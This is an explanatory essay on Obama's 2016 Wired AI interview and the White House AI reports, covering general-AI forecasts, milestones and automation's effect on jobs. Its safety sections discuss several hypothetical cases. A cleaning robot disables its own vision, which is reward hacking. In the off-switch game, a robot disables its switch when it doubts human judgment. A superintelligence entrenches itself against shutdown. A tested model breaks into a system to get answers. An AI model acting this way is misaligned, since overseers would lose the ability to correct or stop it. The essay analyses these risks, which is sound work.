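# Barack Obama and Joi Ito's 2016 Wired Interview on Artificial Intelligence, and the White House Reports of That Year

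## The interview and the three White House reports

On 12 October 2016, Wired magazine published a conversation about artificial intelligence (AI) between President Barack Obama and Joi Ito, then director of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Scott Dadich, Wired's editor-in-chief, moderated. The White House released two National Science and Technology Council documents on AI the same day. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) (the October report) surveyed the technology and its policy questions. Its companion volume, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) (the strategic plan), covered federally funded research. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) (the December report) followed on 20 December, a month before Obama left office.

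The interview and the reports share the same reasoning. Obama and his officials expected machines to keep overtaking people at particular tasks, but thought AI with the full range of human abilities was a long way off. They expected automation to make the country richer while hurting lower-paid workers most. They wanted government to pay for research and to adapt existing regulations before writing broad new rules for AI.

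### The conversation

The three men met in the Roosevelt Room of the White House. Futurism's *Obama*, published the day after the interview appeared, dates the meeting to August 2016. The project had begun that spring, when one of the president's advisers approached Dadich about working with Wired. Dadich did not want an ordinary question-and-answer piece. Roush (2016) relays in *How Wired was guest edited by President Obama* that Dadich went to Washington and invited Obama to guest-edit the November issue. No sitting president had guest-edited a magazine before, according to the news report *Obama to guest-edit issue of Wired magazine* (2016).

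A guest editor at Wired names the ideas and people that matter to him, and the staff turn them into stories, according to Dadich, who is quoted in VOA News' *'Wired' Magazine Edited by Obama Goes Online*. The theme of Obama's issue was "Frontiers". He picked Ito for the conversation about AI, according to MIT News' *President Obama discusses artificial intelligence with Media Lab Director Joi Ito*.

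On 13 October Obama hosted a conference on the same theme, the White House Frontiers Conference, in Pittsburgh with the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University. The White House (2016) announced beforehand that some of the conference's topics would come from the Wired issue. AI fell under "National Frontiers", one of five tracks ranging from personal health to interplanetary travel.

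All quotations from the conversation here come from press reports that reprinted parts of it, not from Wired's full transcript. Those reports cut and frame what they reprint, and they sometimes disagree. Futurism runs a remark about finding "the people who want to use AI for good" straight into a quotation from Obama, whereas MIT News attributes the remark to Ito. MIT News also mixes lines from the magazine with Ito's later explanations. The excerpts are good evidence that Obama held a view, but poor evidence of how he arrived at it in the conversation or qualified it a moment later.

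Ito was an unusual partner for a conversation about a branch of computer science. Futurism introduced him as an entrepreneur, and he described the Media Lab to MIT News as "connective tissue" between computer scientists, social scientists, lawyers and philosophers. His main message to Obama was that AI was no longer a problem only for computer scientists. He also asked whose values the machines would reflect, given how alike their builders were. SiliconANGLE took the headline of *Barack Obama on artificial ‘white male’ intelligence* (2016) from that exchange.

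Ito brought the term "extended intelligence" to the conversation. MIT News explains it as the use of machine learning to augment human capabilities. Ito's own essay on the idea, excerpted in the P2P Foundation's *Extended Intelligence*, argues more broadly that intelligence has always resided in networks of many minds and their tools, never wholly in one person. On that view, a new AI system joins a network that people already belong to. In a later essay, *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*, Ito concluded that people should think about the system that contains both humans and machines instead of humans versus machines.

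The claim that AI can augment people and Ito's larger thesis about where intelligence resides need different kinds of support. Augmentation is a design goal, and a test can show whether a tool meets it. The October report gives an example under the older name "intelligence augmentation". Given images of lymph node cells and asked whether they contained cancer, an AI system erred 7.5 percent of the time and a human pathologist 3.5 percent. Combining the two lowered the error rate to 0.5 percent. Ito's thesis is closer to a proposal about how to use the word "intelligence", and no such experiment could settle it. The MIT Media Lab and the standards organization IEEE later took up the practical side of the idea by setting up a Global Council on Extended Intelligence, which was meant to steer money and talent toward AI projects that would benefit everyone, according to the lab's *A Plea for AI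 That Serves Humanity Instead of Replacing It*.

### What the terms meant in 2016

Obama distinguished generalized AI from specialized AI. He described generalized AI as the kind in science fiction, where computers "start getting smarter than we are" (quoted in Crosbie, *Obama Reassures USA*) and decide that people are not much use. Specialized AI meant using algorithms and computers for "increasingly complex tasks", and Obama thought it was already used in medicine, transportation and electricity supply.

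The reports make nearly the same distinction, but more carefully. They use the term Narrow AI for what Obama called specialized AI, meaning systems for particular applications such as playing strategic games, translating languages, driving cars or recognizing images. The October report adds that Narrow AI is a set of separate problems rather than a single technique, and that each problem is solved with shared methods plus some algorithms made for it alone. General AI is a "notional future AI system" whose behavior would be at least as advanced as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. The strategic plan instead emphasizes flexibility, in that a general system could apply what it had learned in one domain to another.

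AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, shows the difference. It beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It played Go better than the best people but could do nothing else without a good deal of re-engineering.

Obama draws the distinction more loosely. He describes generalized AI as smarter than people, so he doesn't separate General AI, which matches people, from superintelligence, which far exceeds them, as the October report does. A person could consistently expect General AI within a few decades and doubt that superintelligence would ever arrive.

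Behind most of the recent progress lay machine learning. In the older "expert system" approach, programmers sat down with specialists, drew out the rules they used, and wrote those rules into software. Machine learning derives the rule from data. The October report works through the case of an online service that wants to spot fraudulent log-ins:

1. The service collects past log-in attempts, each labeled fraudulent or not with the benefit of hindsight, and divides them into a training set and a test set.
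2. An engineer chooses a model, a mathematical structure that covers a whole range of possible decision rules. Adjustable parameters, often millions of them, determine which rule the model applies.
3. The engineer also chooses an objective function, a formula that scores any setting of the parameters. It typically rewards a close match to the training set and also rewards simpler rules.
4. Training is the search for parameters with a high score. No computer could try every combination, so the skill lies in searching cleverly.
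5. The engineer then runs the trained model on the test set, to learn whether the rule also works on log-ins that played no part in training.

Researchers say that a model that passes the last step "generalizes". The term is unrelated to General AI, since a fraud detector that generalizes perfectly to next week's log-ins still only detects fraud.

Deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind much of the excitement, stacks many layers of simple units loosely modeled on neurons. In an image system, the first layer detects simple patterns, the second finds patterns among those, and so on, sometimes through more than a hundred layers. None of this was wholly new in 2016. The October report attributes the surge in AI since about 2010 to large amounts of data, better learning methods that could use it, and computers fast enough to run those methods.

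Its main example was image recognition. In the ImageNet challenge, a contest in which programs identify what photographs contain, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of about 5 percent. The speed of this improvement surprised experts and helps explain why the White House took up the subject.

The figure shows machines beating people at recognizing images, but only in one contest and by one way of counting errors, and the strategic plan acknowledges how much that measure left out. In 2016, image systems still needed people to label thousands of examples, while a person can often learn from a few. Cluttered scenes with overlapping objects confused most systems, though children manage such scenes easily. Trained models could also fail in ways no person would, such as by identifying an object with high confidence in a picture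 that looks like random noise. Their makers usually could not give a simple account of why a model worked, because they knew every parameter exactly but there were far too many to interpret.

### How the White House made the reports

The work began publicly on 3 May 2016, when Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then serving as deputy U.S. chief technology officer, announced a series of workshops in a blog post (Fortune, 2016). The same month, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) chartered a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, with Felten as one of its two chairs. The subcommittee was part of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. Twenty departments and agencies were members, including the Department of Labor, the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security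 Administration.

Felten had announced four workshops, and OSTP and its partners held five between 24 May and 7 July:

- Seattle, on law and governance
- Washington, on AI for social good
- Palo Alto, on emerging topics
- Pittsburgh, on safety and control
- New York, on social and economic effects

More than 2,000 people attended in person. In June OSTP also published a request for information, an open invitation for written comments on the workshops' topics. On 6 September it released the 161 responses, which came from individuals, academics, non-profit organizations and companies (Felten and Lyons, 2016).

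The consultation was wide for a technical subject, but the people consulted had chosen to take part. The October report cites a "general consensus" of the commenters in its discussion of regulation. There were 161 of them, all volunteers, and some were companies with products to protect. Their consensus is some evidence of informed and interested opinion in the summer of 2016, but little evidence of what the public wanted.

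The subcommittee wrote the October report for readers inside and outside government. The report describes the state of AI, its uses and the policy questions it raises, and ends with recommendations to federal agencies and others. The council thought long-term fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

The strategic plan is narrower in scope. On 15 June the subcommittee directed a sister body, responsible for federal research in networking and information technology, to set priorities for government-funded AI research, especially in areas where industry was unlikely to invest. A task force led by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, produced seven strategies, including long-term basic research, human–AI collaboration, safety,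 shared datasets and the supply of trained researchers. The plan sets no research agenda for any single agency, and it leaves the regulation of AI and its effect on jobs to others.

The December report examined what AI-driven automation might do to the American labor market and how policy could respond. The October report had recommended a separate study of AI's economic effects by the end of the year, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, the White House post announcing the December report. Staff from five White House offices wrote it, including the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), whose economists supplied estimates of which jobs were at risk. By the time it appeared, the election was over and the administration could carry out very little of it. The report described a challenge for "the next Administration and its successors".

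### The president's views and the administration's position

The reports carry more official authority than the interview. Obama spoke for himself in the interview, which Wired edited for print. He was free to speculate and sometimes marked his speculation as such, as when he gave "my impression", based on talks with his top science advisers, of how far off generalized AI was. The council's Committee on Technology reviewed the October report and concurred with its contents. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, signed its covering letter. They also signed the letter that opens the December report, together with the heads of the Council of Economic Advisers, the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council. The administration had thus agreed to stand behind the claims in both reports, though their recommendations did not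 have the force of law.

Where the interview and the reports differ, the reports are the better guide to policy and the interview to Obama's own thinking. Where they agree, neither the interview nor the October report independently confirms the other, because both drew on much the same advice in the same few months. Holdren advised Obama and also chaired the council that issued the October report, and Felten's subcommittee was working on that report when Obama reportedly sat down with Ito.

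## General AI: why it was not a priority in 2016

Obama took the possibility of machines outthinking people seriously enough to discuss it with his science advisers, but he thought the AI already in use deserved more attention. He told Wired that the machines of science fiction either drug people "to keep us fat and happy" or put them in the Matrix. Crosbie reports that Obama believed popular culture had colored the public's view of AI, while specialized AI was "seeping into our lives in all sorts of ways" unnoticed. The one use he saw for science fiction was making people think about choice and free will, which mattered for specialized AI too.

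Obama still wanted someone to watch for general AI. He mentioned talking to people like Elon Musk, and saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show it approaching. He said it might take three decades or five, or never come, but that if it did, today's children or grandchildren would "see it coming and figure it out". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the long-term risks of AI, reprinted the passage in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

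FedScoop's *White House unveils new goals for AI* reports that Obama told his national security team, "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". For the present, he wanted them to focus on hostile actors using AI to break into computer systems.

Obama assumed that General AI was far off and that people would notice it coming early enough to act. His officials developed both ideas in the October report.

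### The October report's argument

The National Science and Technology Council argued that the government could mostly set superintelligence aside for now:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether the fears about superintelligence are right or wrong.
3. Those fears therefore "should have little impact on current policy".

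The fears begin with an "intelligence explosion", in which engineers have a sufficiently intelligent AI design a better one, that one designs a better one still, and machines quickly surpass human intelligence. People might then lose control of critical systems and, at worst, die out. The council thought it far from certain that such an explosion was likely, or even possible. Machine intelligence might instead keep growing gradually after it passed the human level.

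The council wanted policies that would address the security, privacy and safety problems AI already posed and fund research on longer-term capabilities. It expected work on small failures to prepare people for large ones. The October report quotes an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a technical paper from that year, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for achieving an environment free of messes disables its own vision so that it won't find any. Researchers call this reward hacking. A remedy might also work on far more capable machines, so people who fear superintelligence have reason to fund the research, as do people who only want a cleaning robot that works.

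MIRI called the October report "very promising" and singled out its support for longer-term research. MIRI cared most about the risks that the council put last. Its approval shows that people who disagreed about superintelligence could still want some of the same things, as one would expect from the second step of the argument. But Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher, had raised a difficulty for that step in his response to the White House's request for information. He wrote that people in data science often build something and see what happens, and that they should not approach superintelligence that way. If he is right, experience with today's failures is poor preparation for a system whose first serious failure nobody could undo.

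### The forecast

The covering letter to the October report calls it "very unlikely" that machines will match people's broad intelligence within 20 years. Researchers had tried for decades to build up from Narrow AI to General AI and had made little headway. They also had a record of promising too much. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years.

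Professional bodies told the White House much the same. Sven Koenig, responding for the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, wrote that most experts thought superintelligence was decades away and might never arrive. The press then reported the estimate with less uncertainty. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* described such systems only as "decades away".

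The council's own evidence supports less confidence than this. It cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level General AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Someone who gives even odds by 2040 can hardly think it very unlikely by 2036, unless they put almost all of that probability in the last four years. A footnote gives a range of expert opinion from 2030, then 14 years away, to centuries away.

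Another footnote cites two reviews of past forecasts. One covered 95 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012 and found that most were for General AI within about 20 years, which is a good reason to discount claims that it is coming soon. The other found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That applies equally to the council's own 20-year forecast. Officials who took this finding seriously would have treated the arrival date as unknown and made some plans in case General AI came early.

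The forecast still has ten years to run, but progress since 2016 has been much faster than the October report led its readers to expect. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, once a skeptic himself, writes that even with hindsight he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. Nobody understands deep learning well enough to tell which abilities will appear at which scale. This is a fair excuse for officials who failed to foresee this progress, but it also means they had no principle for ruling it out.

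Obama now uses a shorter horizon, at least for the economy. The Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead* quotes him as expecting more economic change "over the next five to 10 years" than the public fully understands.

### Whether the policies are the same

The council's argument depends mostly on its second step. If one set of policies is best whether the fears are right or wrong, the government can adopt it without waiting for experts to agree on how likely the fears are to be right. This logic is sound, but the council said only that the best policies were "almost" the same in both cases, so the probabilities could still matter where the policies differ.

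Suppose a precaution costs *c* whether or not the fears are right, and prevents a loss *L* only if they are. If the probability that they are right is *p*, the precaution is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *c*. At a probability of 1 percent, the loss would have to be more than 100 times the cost. Because human extinction would be a very large loss, the few policies on which the two sides differ could matter more than the many on which they agree. But a large enough *L* would justify nearly any expense, and *p* is guesswork, as is the assumption that the precaution would work. Even so, the government would have to estimate *p* to decide on these policies, which the council's argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

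*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses one such policy, an "Off Switch" that would let governments halt AI development. Nobody has a detailed design for it. The paper asks who should control the switch, how to keep it from people seizing power, whether a US president could halt AI development tomorrow, and how far AI could spread before a switch became infeasible. The last question matters for the council's argument because it suggests that a government that waits for proof may lose the option. But if the fears are wrong, the country will have built an expensive tool that a future government could abuse.

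Milder restraints might only partly pass the council's test. An example would be a law that required companies to let outsiders test their most powerful AI systems and to wait before using a much stronger system to help build the next one.

Outside testing can catch ordinary security flaws, so it is useful even if superintelligence never comes. The waiting period, however, would slow down beneficial work, and it makes sense mainly if AI that improves AI could get out of control.

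Critics of such rules often object that they amount to "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against the AI company Anthropic in October 2025. The charge deserves attention because the largest companies are best able to comply with new rules. It doesn't settle whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a rule that is also needed. People are more likely to accept the harm to competition if they think the danger is large, so they disagree about policy because they disagree about the risk, which the council had expected to make almost no difference to policy.

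The council limited its claim to the "near-to-medium term", so the second step of its argument depends on the first. While General AI is distant, people on both sides want research, expertise and monitoring. As it gets closer, the worried side starts to ask for restrictions that the other side considers wasteful. The argument was reasonable for 2016, but the council needed to say when it would stop applying, or at least how to tell.

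### Milestones and monitoring

The council proposed watching for milestones. At the 2016 workshops and meetings, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that General AI might be approaching. The October report sorts their answers into three kinds.

Some researchers expected Narrow AI to broaden gradually, until a single system could handle a wide range of loosely structured tasks. One milestone they gave was a robot as capable as a person at all routine housecleaning. AI has since broadened a great deal, especially in desk work, and a single system can now write software, analyze a spreadsheet and draft a contract. No robot can yet do all the routine housework that a person can. The housecleaning robot was an awkward choice of milestone, because the council defined General AI by cognitive tasks, and a machine could master all of those and still lack the physical skill to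 clean a house.

Others looked for the unification of AI's methods. In 2016 these were separate, each suited to different applications, and a milestone would be one method that could do the work of several. This has largely happened. Large neural networks, trained first to predict text and then to perform tasks well, now translate, write software, interpret images and prove theorems.

A third group thought that progress depended on solving specific technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. The October report describes a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then learn to translate Chinese into French, or write poetry in Russian, much more quickly. Current language models have passed this milestone by the standards of 2016, since they can do all three tasks without separate training for each.

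AI has passed two of the three milestones and part of the third, but it still does much ordinary paid work less well than people do. Either the milestones were too easy, or they correctly indicate that General AI is close. The October report provides no way to tell which is true, because it never specified how close to General AI each milestone would be.

The report also did not specify what the government should do when a milestone was reached. Recommendation 10 was for the council's AI subcommittee to monitor developments, keep the list of milestones up to date, and report regularly to senior officials, but only to "consider" reporting to the public. Recommendation 11 was for the government to watch AI in other countries, and Recommendation 12 was for companies to tell the government when milestones were likely to be reached soon.

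In the interview, Obama had described a better approach than the milestones, which could serve as warnings but came with no plan for responding. *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More* (Schneier, 2016) quotes him comparing AI threats to pandemics, which no wall can keep out. He said public health systems need both triggers that warn of a new disease and "quick protocols" for producing vaccines.

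In 2016 academics and commercial laboratories did most of the basic research and regularly published it. The council warned that if competition made the companies more secretive, progress would become harder to monitor and public concern might grow. Companies now hold back some of their strongest models, and not only because of competition. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations because the model was so good at hacking. Recommendation 12 relied on companies to volunteer information, though some states have since made part of that reporting compulsory.

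### Switching a machine off

Even a clear warning helps only if people can still intervene. In his 2016 response to the White House, which MIRI excerpted, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, listed "interruptibility" among four research topics ready for funding. This means designing an intelligent algorithm that has no incentive to resist when people interfere with it.

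A machine can have an incentive to avoid being switched off even without a survival instinct. If it pursues a fixed goal, it will usually achieve less of that goal when it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the problem as a game between a person and a robot. The person can press the robot's off switch, and the robot can disable the switch. The robot's goal is whatever is good for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. Say the robot has a plan that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6, and −10 with probability 0.4. It can do one of three things:

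- Carry out the plan at once, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Abandon the plan and switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Leave the switch working and let the person decide. The person allows the plan if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so this is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because the veto removes the possible loss and keeps the possible gain. The same goes for other plans. If a plan's value is *U*, a well-informed veto always yields the larger of *U* and 0, so allowing the veto is, on average, at least as good as acting at once or giving up.

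This depends on several assumptions. The robot must care about the person's good and be unsure whether the plan serves it. A robot certain that the plan is worth +10 gains nothing by letting the person decide. The person must also be able to tell a good plan from a bad one, and waiting must have no downside. If the person instead makes the right decision with probability *q*, whether the plan is good or bad, letting the person decide is worth 6*q* − 4(1 − *q*), or 10*q* − 4. When *q* is below 0.6, this is less than the 2 the robot gets by acting at once, so the robot serves its goal better by disabling the switch. A robot built to help may therefore resist a person whose judgment it rates poorly.

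*On Controllability of AI* (2020) raises further doubts about the model. If the robot has another way to learn what the person wants, it may gain by disabling the switch and learning more before it decides. It is also unclear whether designers can easily make every kind of algorithm safe to interrupt.

A superintelligence might also be hard to stop for more practical reasons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that it could embed itself so deeply in power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. It could also anticipate the attempt and prepare for it. Much of this depends on assuming that the machine is extremely capable and opposes people, and a weaker system might be easy to turn off. But if even part of this is right, Obama's grandchildren would have to act before General AI arrived, while the machines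 were still weak enough to stop, even if they saw it coming.

### Hostile actors

Obama's more immediate worry was an algorithm with a single job, such as getting the nuclear codes and launching missiles. If it taught itself and was very effective, he said, "then you've got problems". FedScoop reports that he considered defending against such tools "not conceptually different" from existing cybersecurity work. He thought defenders would just have to improve because attackers would be improving too.

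The October report is more hopeful about AI and security. Designing and running secure systems took experts a great deal of time, and the council expected automating this work to make strong security much cheaper. It cited the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. In the final on 4 August 2016, autonomous systems competed to find and patch software flaws. In Recommendation 22, the council told agencies to plan for how AI and cybersecurity would affect each other.

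Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview suggests that Obama was right to put cybersecurity near the top of the list. But he had imagined a program built only to attack, and Mythos is a general-purpose model. Work on broader AI produced its hacking ability along with its other abilities, so a government could not easily worry about hacking now and leave broader AI for later.

An attack could also happen without a hostile actor. If engineers test an AI system's hacking skills and reward it for a high score, the system might break into an outside computer because that computer holds the test answers. Such a system would resemble the cleaning robot that disables its own vision more than the enemy Obama told his security team to watch for.

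## Automation, jobs and wages

Obama left the threat of hostile hackers to his security team, but he told Wired that most people had a more ordinary worry: "is my job going to be replaced by a machine?" He raised the subject himself after the conversation had covered regulation, funding and cybersecurity, according to BIEN, a network of basic income researchers and advocates that reprinted much of the exchange.

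Obama expected specialized AI to make the economy far more productive. ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* quotes him as being "on the optimistic side", because after earlier technologies arrived, people had found new jobs and living standards had generally risen. But he thought this period might be "slightly different" because AI applied to so many kinds of work. Highly skilled people could use machines to extend their reach and sell more, while low-skilled people would become "more and more redundant".

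A redundant worker in this sense may still have a job. Obama said that such jobs "may not be replaced, but wages are suppressed". If self-driving trucks put drivers out of work, for example, some might apply for warehouse jobs. Warehouses would then have more applicants and could pay less, even though no machine had replaced a warehouse worker. Obama's claim could therefore be true even when unemployment is low.

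Obama also thought AI might displace "high-skill jobs but ones that are repeatable". The blog post *Barack Obama on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes a remark from the interview that "lawyers or auditors" might disappear, without saying who made it. The speaker was probably Ito, since Obama's reply includes the words "You're also right".

Auditors fit badly with Obama's claim that high-skilled people "do very well in these systems". They have degrees and good salaries, but much of their work is repetitive. If skill matters most, as the White House economists expected, AI will help auditors, but it may replace them if repetition matters more.

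### Why economists expected low-paid workers to lose

Economists call technical change skill-biased when it raises the productivity and pay of higher-skilled workers relative to others. The December report gives examples of both this and the reverse. In the 19th century, mass production let less-skilled workers make what artisans had made, and some English weavers smashed the looms that undercut them. In the late 20th century, computers took over predictable work such as filing and raised the productivity of people who solved problems for a living. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane attributed about 60 percent of the shift in demand toward college graduates between 1970 and 1998 to these changes in tasks.

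The White House expected AI to continue favoring educated workers for at least the next decade. However, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Technology and Innovation* (2016), a chapter of the president's annual economic report published that February, cites research showing that automation had mostly displaced workers in middle-paying jobs, such as bookkeepers and clerks. Low-paid work that required adaptability or personal contact had held up better, though data from the 2000s suggested this pattern was fading.

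The December report also contains a good argument against its own forecast. Companies choose what to automate, and they save more by replacing a highly paid worker than a low-paid one, so inventors can earn more by making highly paid skills unnecessary. Medical imaging technology already let less specialized staff make some diagnoses, and tax software let less-skilled preparers do work that had once needed a certified accountant. The White House economists described this incentive to automate highly paid work, but the estimates they relied on did not account for it.

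### Forty-seven percent or nine percent

The best-known estimate came from Frey and Osborne (2013), whose *The Future of Employment* rated how likely it was that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. Experts first labeled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, as Furth (2016) noted in *The Truth About Low-Wage Jobs and Robots*. A statistical classifier learned from these labels and from official job descriptions how to score the rest. According to JPMorgan Chase, Frey and Osborne counted an occupation as high-risk if it scored 70 percent or more. Those occupations made up 47 percent of US employment and could be automated over perhaps a decade or two.

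The estimate depends heavily on the hand labels. If the experts wrongly decided that machines could do everything in one occupation, the classifier would repeat the mistake for similar ones. The estimate also depends on the cutoff, because an occupation that scores 71 percent adds all its jobs to the total, while one that scores 69 percent adds none.

Researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, objected that machines automate tasks, and that an occupation consists of many tasks. They estimated that only 9 percent of jobs were at risk of disappearing completely. For example, if software can do most bookkeeping, Frey and Osborne's method counts every bookkeeper's job as at risk, while the OECD's excludes bookkeepers who spend much of the day advising clients or training staff.

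The lower figure may understate the risk to jobs. If software does half of each bookkeeper's work, the office might need only five of its ten bookkeepers, even though none of their jobs can be fully automated. Or cheaper bookkeeping might attract enough new clients to keep all ten busy. Neither method predicts which will happen, because both estimate what machines could do, not how employers and customers would respond.

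Spread evenly over 10 to 20 years, even the loss of 47 percent of jobs would come to 2.4 to 4.7 percent a year, while closing and shrinking businesses ordinarily destroy about 6 percent of American jobs every three months. But a cook whose restaurant closes can look for work at another restaurant, and if machines can do the cooking, other restaurants will be letting cooks go too. According to the December report, the danger therefore depended on how fast jobs were lost and whether the losses fell on occupations that people would find hard to leave.

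The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found no meaningfully higher rate of job loss from 2010 to 2016 in occupations susceptible to automation, but added that it might be too soon to see one. Such a comparison can also miss displacement if growing demand adds jobs to an occupation as fast as machines remove them.

### What the 83 percent measured

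The CEA combined Frey and Osborne's scores with wages and got 83 percent for jobs that paid less than $20 an hour, 31 percent for those that paid $20 to $40, and 4 percent for those that paid more than $40. The December report presents these figures as shares of jobs, stating that 83 percent of the jobs below $20 "would come under pressure from automation". The chart's title also refers to a share of jobs, but its axis is labeled "Median Probability of Automation".

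The three numbers are correctly grouped by wage. The Council of Economic Advisers had published the same numbers in February and explained its method. It matched each occupation's automation score to its median hourly wage, sorted the occupations into three wage bands, and took the median score in each band. The median score in the lowest band was 83 percent, which does not mean that 83 percent of jobs were at risk.

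If a band had five occupations of equal size that scored 10, 60, 83, 90 and 95 percent, the median would be 83 percent. Three of the five exceed Frey and Osborne's cutoff of 70 percent, so the share of jobs at high risk would be 60 percent. With other scores, the share could be higher than the median.

The Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016) wrongly reported that low-wage workers had an 83 percent chance of losing their jobs to robots. That figure was only a judgment about what technology could do, and Furth objected that a worker's real chance of losing a job this way was much lower.

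Even with the corrected numbers, low-paid occupations were the easiest to automate by Frey and Osborne's scores. The OECD's data showed a similar pattern by education, with 44 percent of American workers who had not finished high school in highly automatable jobs, compared with 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. A weakness of both methods is that they relied on what people in the early 2010s thought computers would be able to do.

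### The driver estimate

The CEA made its own estimate for occupations that consist mainly of driving. For each one, its economists estimated the share of jobs that self-driving vehicles might replace or substantially change, based on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of existing and planned technology. For heavy-truck drivers, they estimated 80 to 100 percent of 1,678,280 jobs, or about 1.34 to 1.68 million.

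| Drivers | Jobs in May 2015 | Weight | Jobs threatened or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and tractor-trailer trucks | 1,678,000 | 0.80–1.0 | 1,343,000–1,678,000 |
| Light trucks and delivery | 827,000 | 0.20–0.60 | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special-client buses | 506,000 | 0.30–0.40 | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed ride-hailing | 364,000 | 0.90–1.0 | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxis and chauffeured cars | 181,000 | 0.60–1.0 | 109,000–181,000 |
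| Transit and intercity buses | 169,000 | 0.60–1.0 | 101,000–169,000 |
| All groups | 3,724,000 | | 2.2–3.1 million |

School-bus drivers have low weights because someone would still have to look after the children.

The total includes jobs that would change without disappearing and leaves out new ones, such as extra warehouse work if cheaper transportation led people to order more goods, so it is not a net loss. It also leaves out indirect losses, such as those among dispatchers and at roadside restaurants. emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 2* (2016) mentioned both groups and criticized the White House for not estimating how many jobs AI would create. The CEA gave no date for the changes, warning that they could take years or decades because companies adopt a technology well after it becomes possible.

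Obama said in the interview that self-driving technology was "essentially here". Ten years later, driverless robotaxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but people still drive nearly all heavy trucks. A company can't remove the driver until the vehicle can handle almost every situation it may meet on the road, so a system that handles most trips well can be in use for years without replacing any drivers.

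Heavy-truck drivers make up more than half of the CEA's total, and taxi and ride-hailing drivers only about a fifth. Even if robotaxis took over every paid ride in the country, most of the estimate would remain untested. Employment figures for drivers could also hide jobs lost to automation, because online shopping creates delivery work.

The CEA worried about pay as well as jobs. Truck and delivery drivers earned more than other people with the same education, and those who lost their jobs might not find work that paid as much.

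### Office work

In 2016 the White House economists expected people to keep their advantage in creativity, judgment, social intelligence and manual dexterity. They were right about dexterity, but AI reached well-paid office work before it could clean a house. The Washington Examiner's *Your job is AI-proof. Your tax dollars aren’t* (2026), an opinion piece, describes enormous demand for qualified tradespeople while white-collar workers worry about AI.

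Low-paid work is also at risk. Weller's *President Obama* listed fry cooks, call center workers and supermarket cashiers among those whom the CEA's figures had put at high risk. Language models can answer many of the questions that call centers receive, but they can't lift a basket out of a deep fryer. The two jobs pay about equally badly, so wages don't predict which one language models threaten. Whether the work involves words and data or physical objects matters more. Obama's test, whether a job is repetitive, did better than wages, but it doesn't explain why AI is good at programming, much of which is not repetitive.

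Obama's examples have changed accordingly. In Milan in May 2017, he warned that AI could widen the gap between the haves and the have-nots (Kowitt, 2017, *Why Barack Obama Is Worried About the Future of Work*). At Hamilton College in New York in April 2025, he said AI "can code better than let's call it 60%, 70% of coders now", according to Black Enterprise's *Former President Barack Obama Weighs In On The Human Touch Vs. AI*. The Obama Foundation reports that he has more recently said AI is already replacing coding jobs in Silicon Valley and may soon be better than some trained radiologists at recognizing patterns.

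These are one observer's impressions, and skill at coding doesn't necessarily lead to lost jobs. A company with a good coding model might fire programmers, or it might find software so cheap that it orders much more and keeps the programmers to specify and check it. The entrepreneur and former presidential candidate Andrew Yang forecast in February 2026 that millions of white-collar workers would lose their jobs within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest (quoted in Fore, 2026). So far automation has not produced mass unemployment.

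Even if office hiring fell sharply, it would be hard to tell how much of the fall was due to AI. Companies also hire less when borrowing is expensive or when they hired too many people the year before, and executives may prefer to blame AI for layoffs that had other causes. Young workers suffer in any hiring slump because they are the ones looking for a first job. Comparing occupations that AI can do with ones it can't would help, but many of the first group are in the technology industry, which has its own booms and slumps.

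### The end of work

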